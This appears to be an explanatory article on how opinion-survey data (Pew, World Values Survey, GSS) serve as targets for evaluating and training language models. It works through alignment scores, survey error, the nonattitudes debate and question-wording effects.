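# Using opinion surveys as the reference for what people think when evaluating and training language models

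## How survey answers become targets for language models

Researchers now commonly use opinion surveys as a reference for judging the opinions that language models express. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. People ask these assistants about topics that have no answer key, such as guns, abortion, immigration and religion. Since about 2023, researchers have therefore given survey questions to models and compared the models' answers with people's. Some now also train models to reproduce the human answers.

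Most of the human data come from Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey (WVS). Pew is a nonpartisan American organization that surveys the public in the United States and abroad. The WVS is an academic project that has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981, in rounds that each last several years.

Turning questionnaire answers into a number used to grade a model takes several decisions, and few of them are visible in the final score. The easiest way to see them is to follow one question through the whole process.

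### From a screen to a distribution

In April 2017 Pew Research Center showed US adults a list of things that some people blame for gun violence and asked how much each one contributes. For the ease with which people can legally obtain guns, 30% answered "a great deal", 29% "a fair amount", 27% "not too much" and 13% "not at all", while less than half a percent gave no answer. These figures come from Pew's *Wave 25 March & Wave 26 April Combined Final Topline* (2017). A topline lists every question with the percentage for each answer.

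Survey researchers call a question together with its answer options an item. This one is a closed question, because respondents have to pick from a fixed list. One round of a repeated survey is a wave, and this was wave 26 of the American Trends Panel (ATP), Pew's standing panel of randomly recruited US adults. The mode is how people take the survey, for instance on the web, by telephone or face to face. Item nonresponse means that someone took the survey but skipped this item, and unit nonresponse means that someone Pew invited never took the survey.

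Each click ends up as one cell in a data file. Pew releases a row for every anonymous respondent, with an identification number, demographic details, the answers and a weight. The weight is the number by which an analyst multiplies that person's answer so that the sample matches known facts about the population. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, write the share of people giving answer *a* as

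$$\pi(a) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \mathbb{1}[x_i = a]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the answer of respondent *i*, $w_i$ is that respondent's weight, and the bracket counts as 1 if the answer was *a* and 0 otherwise. Take four respondents. Two chose "a great deal" and have weights of 0.5 and 1. One chose "a fair amount" and has a weight of 1, and the last chose "not at all" and has a weight of 1.5. Counting heads puts "a great deal" at 50%. The formula puts it at 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5%.

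A population's opinion distribution on a question is the share of people who chose each answer. It is more detailed than the figure the public usually sees. Pew Research Center's *America's Complex Relationship With Guns*, the write-up for general readers, combines the first two answers into a single figure of 60%. In the same chapter, that figure is 76% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and 39% among Republicans and people who lean Republican. It is 44% among gun owners and 67% among people who don't own guns.

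So one item yields many opinion distributions, and no single set of model answers can match all of them. A researcher has to choose one to compute from the survey data, and then compares a model with this target distribution or trains the model towards it.

The target can vary slightly even when the survey question and population are fixed. Pew's published percentages are based on the 3,930 people who answered both the March and April surveys, because Pew covered the two in one report. The best-known dataset for testing models lists 4,168 responses for the April survey, wave 26. "What Americans said in wave 26" can therefore mean two slightly different things, though the difference is probably harmless here.

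### OpinionQA and the alignment score

That dataset is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built it from 15 American Trends Panel (ATP) surveys that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021, each with between 2,524 and 10,221 responses. Its 1,498 questions cover topics from guns and driverless cars to trust in science, race, privacy, family life and economic inequality. For every question, the dataset gives the opinion distribution of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion, party and marital status, which makes about 90,000 possible targets.

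They tried to change Pew's wording as little as possible, but some editing was unavoidable because the model gets the questions one at a time rather than in sequence, as a person does. They rewrote items that referred back to an earlier question, dropped items whose text depended on an earlier answer, and turned list entries into full questions. The gun item needed this last change because "the ease with which people can legally obtain guns" is not a question by itself.

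The model then gets the question in multiple-choice form, with a letter in front of each option. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Santurkar's team took the probabilities of the option letters, set the refusal option aside for a separate comparison, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. These rescaled probabilities are the model's counterpart to the human opinion distribution.

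To compare the two they needed a distance. Many standard measures take no account of the order of the options, which causes trouble with survey scales. Suppose every human answered "a great deal". A model that puts everything on "a fair amount" is nearly right, and one that puts everything on "not at all" is as wrong as it can be, yet an order-blind measure gives both the same distance. The team therefore numbered the options 1, 2, 3, 4 (with a special position for some middle options) and used the Wasserstein distance. This is the least amount of work that turns one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. The alignment score over a set of questions *Q* is then

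$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1} \right)$$

where *N* is the number of answer options, leaving out refusal. Dividing by *N* − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1, and 1 means a perfect match.

Here is the calculation for one invented question with four options. The quick way to compute the Wasserstein distance on an ordered scale is to add up each distribution's shares from left to right, then sum the gaps between the two running totals.

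| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Humans, running total | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 10% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 0.50. Moving the answers gives the same result, because ten percentage points of the model's answers must move two steps to reach "a great deal" and another ten must move three. With four options, the largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.50/3 = 0.83.

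That is not a good score. A guess of 25% for every option, which shows no leaning, would have a distance of 0.40 from the same humans and score 0.87. Human answers to survey questions are usually spread out, so nearly any spread-out guess scores between 0.80 and 0.90. The informative differences are fairly small and near the top of the scale, so small errors in the human data matter more than one might expect.

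The 2023 results show the same narrowing of answers. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long superseded, so the scores are not evidence about current systems. The smallest, ada, a base model (trained only to continue internet text), scored 0.822 for similarity to political moderates. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the company had tuned with human feedback to be more helpful, scored 0.705. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which cannot closely match the answers of a divided public. It was also closer to liberals (0.721) than to people who call themselves very conservative (0.661). Overall, most of the models matched the general public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change, and all 60 groups of people in the comparison were closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

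### The same idea across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States and only English. A few months later, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the WVS. The target is the distribution of a country's answers to each question. The published formula divides the number of respondents in the country who chose an option by the number who answered, without applying weights.

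GlobalOpinionQA also uses a different measure of similarity, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Unlike OpinionQA's measure, it doesn't account for the order of the answer options, so scores from the two are not on the same scale, even when both come from Pew questions.

The team, at the AI company Anthropic, tested one of the company's models of that time. When given the questions with no further instruction, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its probabilities were much more concentrated on one answer than the responses of any country's public. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans,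 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians had chosen it. Flaws in the survey data could not plausibly explain a gap that large, but they could explain the gaps of only a few points on many other questions.

### Why surveys, and what the researchers conceded

Santurkar and colleagues gave four reasons for starting from surveys. Experts choose the topics. The questions are worded carefully to be unambiguous and capture the nuances of an issue. Every question comes with answers from people in many demographic groups. And the multiple-choice format is easy to put into a prompt. Durmus and colleagues similarly argued that the surveys are backed by serious social science, that their respondents come from around the world, and that a choice from a list is easier to score objectively than an open answer.

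The multiple-choice format makes a survey easy to give to a model, but it has no bearing on whether the answers capture what people think. The other reasons do concern that, and they are good reasons to prefer a survey to a list of political questions that a researcher made up quickly. Pew pilots its questions in focus groups and test interviews. The WVS requires each country to draw a random sample of at least 1,200 adults and to test its translation before use. These steps don't make the resulting percentages exact, and neither team claimed that they did.

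Santurkar's team noted that survey answers can shift with details such as how specific a question is, and that the ATP has had trouble with social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. They added that their findings hold only for the United States, and that a model's choice among lettered options may not predict what it writes in a normal conversation. Durmus and colleagues wrote that all the assumptions and caveats of the social science they relied on also apply to their work. They said that averaging the answers within a country hides disagreement there, and that the surveys weren't designed to test language models, so it is uncertain what the questions measure when a model answers them.

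Neither paper recommended aiming for a high score. Santurkar and colleagues presented OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched the public perfectly would match its prejudices too. Durmus and colleagues said they wanted to measure which views a model over- or under-represents, and made no claim about the ideal level of representation.

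### From measuring to training

Within two years, researchers were training models on the survey distributions. Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 questions in later ATP waves, leaving out every wave that OpinionQA uses. For testing only, they added 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey by the research organization NORC. SubPOP pairs each question with the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans, Hindus or people earning less than $30,000, giving about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer distribution.

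Training works as follows. The model reads a short text that identifies a group, then the survey question with its lettered options. Its probabilities for the letters form a predicted distribution $p_\theta$, and the survey supplies the human one, $p_H$. The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{a} p_H(a) \log \frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

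This quantity is large when many people in the group gave answers to which the model assigns low probability, so to keep it small, the model has to assign enough probability to every common answer. Training a model on the full distribution of answers brought it closer to the human answers in OpinionQA than training it on only the most popular answer to each question. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.106, compared with 0.163.

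They trained four openly available models, three of modest size and one with 70 billion parameters, and report that the distance on OpinionQA fell by 32–46% compared with the best earlier methods. (The averages in their results table give a narrower range, roughly 32–40%.) For the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, the distance fell from 0.173 with a well-chosen prompt to 0.106 after training. Giving every option the same probability yields 0.178, so before training the model was hardly better than a uniform guess. Redrawing the human sample at random and comparing it with the original yields 0.031, which is roughly as close as any model could get. Training closed about half of the gap between the prompted model and that limit.

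The gains carried over to the GSS, to topics outside the training data and to groups the models had not seen in training, such as age brackets. This is evidence that the models learned something general about how Americans answer surveys, but weaker evidence that they learned what Americans think. Pew and NORC are separate organizations with separate methods, but both ask closed questions of people who agreed to take a survey. If closed questions shift people's answers in a certain direction, the shift appears in both the training and test data, and a model that learns it will score better.

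In SubPOP's defense, its purpose differs from the one the OpinionQA team warned about. Suh and colleagues want to help survey designers test questions and find groups that need a larger sample before fieldwork starts, and people would still answer the final survey. The right target is therefore whatever the survey will record, including its quirks. This reasoning doesn't apply if a developer uses the same data to shape what an assistant says by default. For either use, errors in the target matter more in training than in evaluation, because a wrong score can be corrected later, while training puts the error into the model.

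More recent papers still use survey answers as targets. *AlignSurvey* (2025) presents SurveyLM, a family of models trained on survey data, which beat general-purpose models at predicting structured answers on three survey datasets, including the GSS. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base models with models that have had further training. Instead of choosing a lettered option, each model answers as if in an interview, and a second model sorts the reply into one of the survey's categories. This addresses one of the weaknesses that Santurkar's team admitted, but only for the model's answers. The human answers still come from a survey's answer categories, and the paper calls them "ground-truth distributions".

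### Where error can enter

Survey methodologists use a standard scheme, the total survey error framework, to describe what can go wrong between an opinion and a percentage. It has two branches. The first concerns what the survey asks. Designers write an item to capture something they want to know, collect an answer and code it. The item may capture something else, the respondent may give an answer that differs from what they believe, and the coding may distort the answer. The second branch concerns who answers. Designers choose a population to describe, draw a sample from a list of its members, get replies from part of the sample and weight them. The list may leave people out, the sample may be unusual by chance, those who reply may differ from those who don't, and the weights may correct too little or too much.

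Of all these errors, only the chance variation from sampling reliably shrinks as the number of respondents grows. A survey that asks ten million people a misleading question gives a very precise but wrong estimate. Weights can't correct this error either, because they change only how much each respondent counts.

The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the target is a distance *e* from the true opinion distribution, the distance between model and target can be off by at most *e* in either direction. If a survey puts five percentage points of the public at one end of a four-step scale when they belong at the other end, *e* is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and the score for that question can be wrong by up to 0.05. Over hundreds of questions, random errors largely cancel in the average, but errors in a consistent direction do not. In the 2023 results, ada's scores for the five ideological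 groups, from very conservative to very liberal, all lay between 0.791 and 0.822, so a consistent error of 0.05 would be larger than that whole range.

Turning a survey into a target also involves extra steps, such as rewriting items or numbering the options, which can add to any error already in the survey. Together, the two branches give a list of choices that anyone building a target has to make, knowingly or not.

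| Branch | Point in the process | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| What is asked | From opinion to answer | Whether to read an answer as a view the person already held |
| What is asked | Wording and order | Which items to keep, and how to replace the context that earlier questions gave |
| What is asked | Answer format | How to handle forced choices and middle options, and whether to combine web and interviewer data |
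| What is asked | Missing answers | Whether "don't know" and refusals belong in the distribution |
| Who answers | Recruitment and nonresponse | Whether to apply the weights, and how far to trust them |
| Who answers | Sample size | How large an error margin to put on each target |
| Both | Several countries | Whether translated items are comparable, and how to combine countries |
| Both | Time | How old a wave may be before it describes a different public |

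Total survey error is the difference between a survey's results and what is true of the population. The choice of whether a model should give the population's answers as its own does not fit in either branch, because even a survey with no error would leave it open.

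## What a person's survey answer records

The 30% who answered "a great deal" to Pew's gun question may have held that view for years or formed it in the few seconds before they clicked, and the data file looks the same either way. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how common each case is. What a language model learns by matching the percentage depends on the answer.

### Four steps to a click

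The standard description of how people answer survey questions comes from *The Psychology of Survey Response*, by the psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. Effortmark's *Book review* lists their four steps as comprehension (understanding the question), retrieval (recalling something relevant), judgment (deciding what it implies) and response (reporting the result).

A man who reads Pew's question about how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence has to decide what "gun violence" covers. He may think of school shootings, while the next respondent thinks of suicides. Then he recalls whatever comes to mind, say a news story about a killer who bought a rifle in a shop, and his own background check. These point in different directions, so he has to weigh them. He decides that easy access matters somewhat, but that isn't one of the options,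 so he has to choose between "a fair amount" and "not too much". He may also adjust his answer if he worries about how it looks.

The data file records only the answer a respondent finally selects. A person with a settled view on guns can recall it and skip most of the work of forming an answer. Researchers disagree about how many respondents have a settled view to recall.

People who don't have a view can also skip the work. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, contrasts optimizing, which means going through all the steps carefully, with satisficing, which means giving a good enough answer to save effort. A mild satisficer understands, recalls and judges a little carelessly. A strong one doesn't recall or judge at all and looks for an option that seems reasonable. Satisficing is more likely when the question is hard, or when the respondent is tired, bored or not used to thinking about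 such things. Pew's gun item was part of a list with the same four options for every entry, so a bored respondent could click "a fair amount" all the way down. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts satisficing as a useful supplement to the four-step model, because that model neglects motivation.

### Converse and the people who guess

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published the analysis that started the debate over what survey answers record. Researchers at the University of Michigan had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between people's answers two years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help at all. On a typical question,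 about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. People's party loyalties were far more stable.

Converse ruled out ordinary changes of mind for two reasons. The overall percentages barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel changes in the other almost exactly. And the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the 1956 answers should have been less accurate predictors than the 1958 ones.

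That left what Converse called a "black and white" model, in which some people have an opinion and never change it, and everyone else has none. Under this model, people without an opinion pick an answer at random, called a nonattitude, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

Three interviews are enough to test the model. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been guessing, so the switchers' 1958 answers should be uncorrelated with their 1960 answers. The people who didn't switch are a mixture of firm believers and guessers who happened to pick the same side twice. For a question on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, the model predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate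 had a real opinion on this question.

Converse had picked this question because it was abstract and remote from most people's lives, which made it the most likely to fit. The other questions fit less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had really changed their minds on those.

Other evidence also shows that people give opinions on matters they know little about, and some even give them on laws that don't exist. Smith cites a Gallup survey from the 1970s in which 96% had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, while 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced and 8% wrongly thought it was. Only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. But a person can sensibly want a balanced budget without knowing the current figures, so this doesn't show that the answers were meaningless. Smith argues that attitudes and nonattitudes lie on a continuum, with many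 weak or half-formed views between them, and that sorting people into only two groups hides this.

### Achen's reply: blame the question

*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) reanalyzed the data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Achen argued that people have stable opinions, and that almost all the inconsistency in their answers comes from questions and answer options so vague that the same opinion produces different answers on different days.

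The simplest version of the reasoning (Achen's own model uses somewhat different assumptions) goes as follows. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of a question, the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. Let $s_{12}$ be the correlation between people's true opinions at the first and second interviews, and $s_{23}$ the same for the second and third. If the errors at different interviews are unrelated, the correlations between the recorded answers are

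$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

and therefore $\rho = r_{12}\, r_{23} / r_{13}$. Suppose that all three recorded correlations are 0.4, which is close to the pattern Converse found. Then $\rho$ is 0.4 and both true correlations are 1. The same fact that Converse took as a sign of guessing, that four years predict as well as two, now means that nobody's opinion changed and the question measured it badly.

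The formula can't show that the noise comes from the question, though, because $\rho$ covers everything that varies at random from one interview to the next, including the guesses of people with no opinion. If guessing causes the noise, it should be much worse among people who know and care little about politics. Achen tested this and found that such differences between people were slight.

Converse had already tried to answer the objection that the questions were bad. He looked at people who had raised a subject, such as race, on their own elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that subject were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty, so the wording was evidently clear enough for people who cared about the subject. But these groups were small and unusual, and the two findings are hard to reconcile.

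### Zaller and Feldman: many opinions at once

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) dropped an assumption both sides shared, that a person with an opinion has only one. Zaller and Feldman start from similar data, a 1980 panel study that asked two policy questions twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to a question both times, when about 30% would have done so by chance. In their view, most people hold a mix of "considerations", meaning reasons for favoring one side of an issue or the other. A survey question brings a few of these to mind, with a bias towards whatever the person has thought about recently, and the person answers with the average of those few. Someone who rarely thinks about the issue may have only one consideration ready, which then decides the answer.

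Interviewers for a 1987 study questioned 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. They asked standard policy questions and had people say in their own words what came to mind. One respondent, a teacher, strongly favored more government services in May because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted spending cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had real reasons both times, so "no opinion" and "misunderstood the question" are both poor descriptions. Another respondent expressed much the same conflicting thoughts in both interviews but still changed sides.

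This kind of conflict was common. When interviewers made people discuss the issue before answering, about three quarters showed some ambivalence. People with conflicting thoughts also gave less stable answers. Among people asked for their thoughts right after the policy question, those whose remarks all favored one side gave the same answer in both months 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those whose remarks were evenly balanced did so 50% to 59% of the time, though these groups had only 7 to 11 people each. Remarks from a single interview hardly predicted instability. People mostly didn't notice the conflict, because only one side had come to mind each time.

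Making people think before answering did not make their answers more consistent, although it should have if people normally answer from a hasty search of memory. Less-informed people became less consistent. Zaller and Feldman say the comparison was flawed because only the ordinary version of the question let people say they had no interest in the issue, which removed many of the least-informed people from that group. They also cite experiments suggesting that asking people for reasons brings arguments to mind at the expense of feelings. Either explanation could be right, but they proposed both after seeing the result.

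Their theory has a practical advantage over the other two because it also explains why changing a question's wording, or the question before it, can change people's answers. Such changes bring different considerations to mind.

### One percentage, three different publics

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question with two options, and 600 are in favor. For each account, the table describes a hypothetical public that would produce this result. The third column uses Zaller and Feldman's example of people whose considerations are 80% on one side and who answer based on the first consideration that comes to mind.

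| | Many people guess | The question is unclear | People have mixed considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 280 firmly in favor, 80 firmly against, 640 with no opinion who flip a coin | 667 in favor, 333 against, but one answer in five comes out wrong | 667 with four in five considerations in favor, 333 with four in five against |
| Answers in favor | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Same answer in a second interview | 680 | 680 | 680 |
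| In favor, among people with a fixed opinion | 78% | 67% | No such group |

A second interview doesn't distinguish the columns, since 680 people repeat their answer in each. Converse's test with three interviews hardly does better. Among people who switched sides between the first two interviews, the correlation between the second and third answers is zero in all three columns. Among the others, it is 0.48 in the first column and 0.50 in the other two. The striking fit on power and housing is therefore weaker evidence for pure guessing than it seems. No number of interviews with this question could separate the second column from the third, because a question that records the wrong answer one time in five and a person with one contrary thought in five produce the same sequences of answers.

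A model that puts 60% on "in favor" gets a perfect alignment score in all three cases. In the first case, it has mostly learned how people guess, because 320 of the 600 favorable answers came from coin flips. It would score only 0.82 against the people who have an opinion. In the second, its answer understates a real two-to-one majority, and it would score 0.93 against the true opinions. In the third, the answers don't reflect a fixed distribution that the model could be compared with. The model has learned how often favorable thoughts come up when people meet this question in this questionnaire, which may not predict well what the same people would say in a conversation that raises other points.

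The 60% also doesn't determine how consistent any one person is. A public in which 600 people are always in favor and 400 never are would produce the same figure as the three publics in the table. Anyone who uses a model to simulate individual respondents, and questions each of them more than once, has to get data on consistency from somewhere else.

Satisficing makes the problem worse, because people's shortcuts aren't necessarily random, as coin flips are. If 60% of the 640 people without an opinion pick the first option on the screen, and that option is "in favor", the total in favor rises from 600 to 664.

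Guessing can also create false differences between groups. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) found that older respondents and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. Suppose that in each of two groups, 78% of the people with an opinion are in favor, and the people without one guess at random. If 30% of the first group guess, the survey shows 69% in favor, and if 64% of the second group guess, it shows 60%. A model trained on separate targets for each group would learn this nine-point gap, even though people with an opinion are equally likely to be in favor in both groups. Datasets that cover dozens of demographic groups, such as OpinionQA and SubPOP, could have this problem.

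### What later panels found

Researchers can test whether vague wording hides stable opinions by asking several questions on the same topic and averaging the answers. If it does, the errors should partly cancel and the averages should be more stable than single answers. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder did this in 2008 and concluded that most people do have stable views, at least on broad areas of policy. But Freeder, Lenz and Turney point out in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019) that averaging reduces random noise from any source. It would also steady the results for someone who draws on mixed considerations, since each question brings up a few more of them. Greater stability is therefore evidence against the view that everyone is purely guessing, but it doesn't show that vague questions caused the instability.

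It is more informative to see whose answers remain unstable after the averaging. Earlier studies had compared people with much and little general political knowledge, and had found anything from almost no difference to a moderate one. Freeder and colleagues used a narrower measure, whether a respondent could say which party or candidate stood further to the left on the issue in question. They applied it to American and British panels, mostly from the 1970s and 1990s. These are the average correlations between the first and last interviews in six comparisons on economic policy:

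| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| By number of questions averaged (one or four) | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| By number of issues on which people placed the parties or candidates correctly (none or four, with all four questions averaged) | 0.34 | 0.82 |

So for people who couldn't place the parties on any of the issues, even an average of four questions was no more stable than the single answers that had troubled Converse. The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue where they knew the parties' positions than on one where they didn't, a difference that fixed traits such as age or general attentiveness can't explain.

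A defender of Achen could reply that someone who places the parties correctly also understands the question, so the others may have opinions that the wording doesn't capture. This is possible, but it gives up the claim that the questions are about equally unclear to everybody. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They don't claim that knowing the party line causes the stability. Some people adopt their party's position, and others care about an issue first and then learn where the parties stand.

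The strict versions of both older accounts look wrong. Too many people have reasons for their shifting answers to fit Converse's view that they answer at random. The instability is also concentrated among people who don't follow the issue, which suggests that the questions aren't the main cause. Zaller and Feldman's account fits better, if we add that people often guess on remote subjects. Hill and Kriesi's 2001 analysis of panels with four interviews also supported Converse and Zaller over measurement error.

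Nearly all of this evidence concerns government policy, and many Pew items are about other things, such as family life or a person's own experience with guns, where people have more to recall. Even on policy, people who couldn't place the parties still had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools, so a target made from abortion questions is more likely to describe views people already held than one made from questions about the government's proper role in the economy.

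For questions that Pew has asked its panel more than once, someone building a target could use the respondent files to check how many people gave the same answer twice. OpinionQA's distributions can't be used for this because they contain only percentages. Close agreement between two polls doesn't show that individuals kept their answers either, since in Converse's data the percentages stayed almost the same while large numbers of people changed sides.

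## Choosing questions: wording, order and lost context

Zaller and Feldman argued that a survey question brings only a few of a person's considerations to mind. If so, different wording should bring up different considerations and change some answers. Pollsters can measure this effect with a split-sample experiment, in which they divide respondents at random, give each half a different version of a question and compare the percentages. The halves differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

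### The same issue in different words

In 1940 Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, reports that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. So at least 21% of the public would neither allow nor forbid them. These answers may be consistent, since "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes from later experiments that the two questions are equally valid, and that people express similar attitudes differently in answering them. This is awkward for anyone who needs a single target for a language model, because neither figure is a distorted version of the other.

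The difference between asking about "forbidding" and "not allowing" something usually replicates, but not always. In the 1989 General Social Survey (GSS), 19% of Americans wanted the law to forbid marriages between Black and white people, while 32% did not want the law to allow them. In the same survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it, which is no real difference.

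In their wording experiments of the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the forbid/allow comparison and also tried a subtler edit. In 1974 they asked whether someone who opposes all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" or, in a second version of the question, "allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, tried the same edit on 23,370 people in 11 countries. It added 2.8 percentage points in the United States and between 3.5 and 8 points in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but made no significant difference in the other six countries. A researcher therefore can't measure a wording effect in one country and use it to correct the figures from another. Differences between samples can also be larger than wording effects. The study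 had two American samples, and with identical wording, 82.0% of one and 93.7% of the other would have allowed the speech.

Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* gives more examples. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", only 43% did. The two versions differ somewhat in meaning, because a person can consistently support a war but oppose it if it might cause thousands of U.S. casualties. A 2005 experiment came closer to changing only the wording. 51% favored letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", and 44% favored letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide".

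Guides and textbooks use such examples because the effects are large, so the examples are a poor indication of what to expect from an ordinary question. The GSS gives a fairer picture. It asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on 11 areas, and since 1984 a random part of each sample has heard alternative names for all of them. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) pooled 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 people. The table shows the absolute difference between the two wordings in the share of people who answered "too little".

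| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | 43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | 4.0 |
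| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | 1.3 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | 1.0 |
| The military, armaments and defense | National defense | under 1 |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | under 1 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | under 1 |

The median difference is 4 points, and three of the 11 pairs differ by more than 10. Some pairs also differ in substance, since a person may want more done about crime without wanting to spend more on the police. The size of the difference is hard to guess in advance. Replacing "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries" changed almost nothing, while a similar replacement for "welfare" changed the answers of nearly half the public. The welfare difference was at least 38 points in all 15 surveys.

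The word "welfare" may not have this effect everywhere. In June 2024 YouGov asked half of 1,105 Americans about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. With about 550 people in each half, a 44-point gap would have been obvious. But YouGov's questions differed from the GSS's, asking for instance whether most recipients have jobs, and its alternative wording did not mention the poor. The words "the poor" may account for much of the GSS result.

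In another poll, YouGov found that fewer Americans expressed positive attitudes about "undocumented immigrants" than about "illegal immigrants", even though "illegal" may sound more hostile. YouGov suggests that people may be less familiar with "undocumented".

Unless a survey randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, researchers usually can't tell a wording effect from a change of opinion. In the 2014 GSS, 62% of Americans thought the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor". AP-NORC (2025) found that 54% thought the government spent too little on "assistance for those in need". The eight-point difference could come from the new wording, 11 years of events or both.

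### A wording effect as large as the party gap

Benchmarks such as OpinionQA are meant to detect differences between groups, so the gap between groups is a natural yardstick for a wording effect. AP-NORC's *Inequality* (2015) breaks down the 2014 GSS answers by party. These are the percentages who said the country spends too much:

| | On welfare | On assistance to the poor | Difference between wordings |
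|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 12% | 37 points |
| Republicans | 72% | 21% | 51 points |
| Democrats | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| Difference between parties | 37 points | 16 points | |

Changing the wording shifted the public's answers by 37 points. The gap between Republicans and Democrats on welfare, then the largest on record, was also 37 points. On assistance to the poor, the party gap was less than half that. Democrats who heard "welfare" were more likely to say "too much" than Republicans who heard "assistance to the poor". Someone who took the Democratic target from the "welfare" version and the Republican target from the other would conclude that Democrats are more opposed to such spending.

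The same problem affects the alignment score. Among the whole public, 62% answered "too little", 24% "about right" and 12% "too much" for assistance, compared with 19%, 29% and 49% for welfare. If we number the options 1 to 3 and leave out the few people who gave no answer, the two distributions have an alignment score of only 0.59 with each other. A uniform guess, which uses no information about American opinion, would score 0.74 against the assistance answers and 0.85 against the welfare answers. A model that reproduced the answers to one wording perfectly would therefore score much lower on the other wording than a uniform guess would.

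Comparisons between groups are more reliable if everyone hears the same wording. In both versions, Republicans' odds of saying "too much" were about five times those of Democrats. The gap in percentage points is smaller for assistance mainly because few people in either party chose "too much". But an alignment score is calculated from percentages rather than odds, so the parties would still score as more alike on assistance than on welfare.

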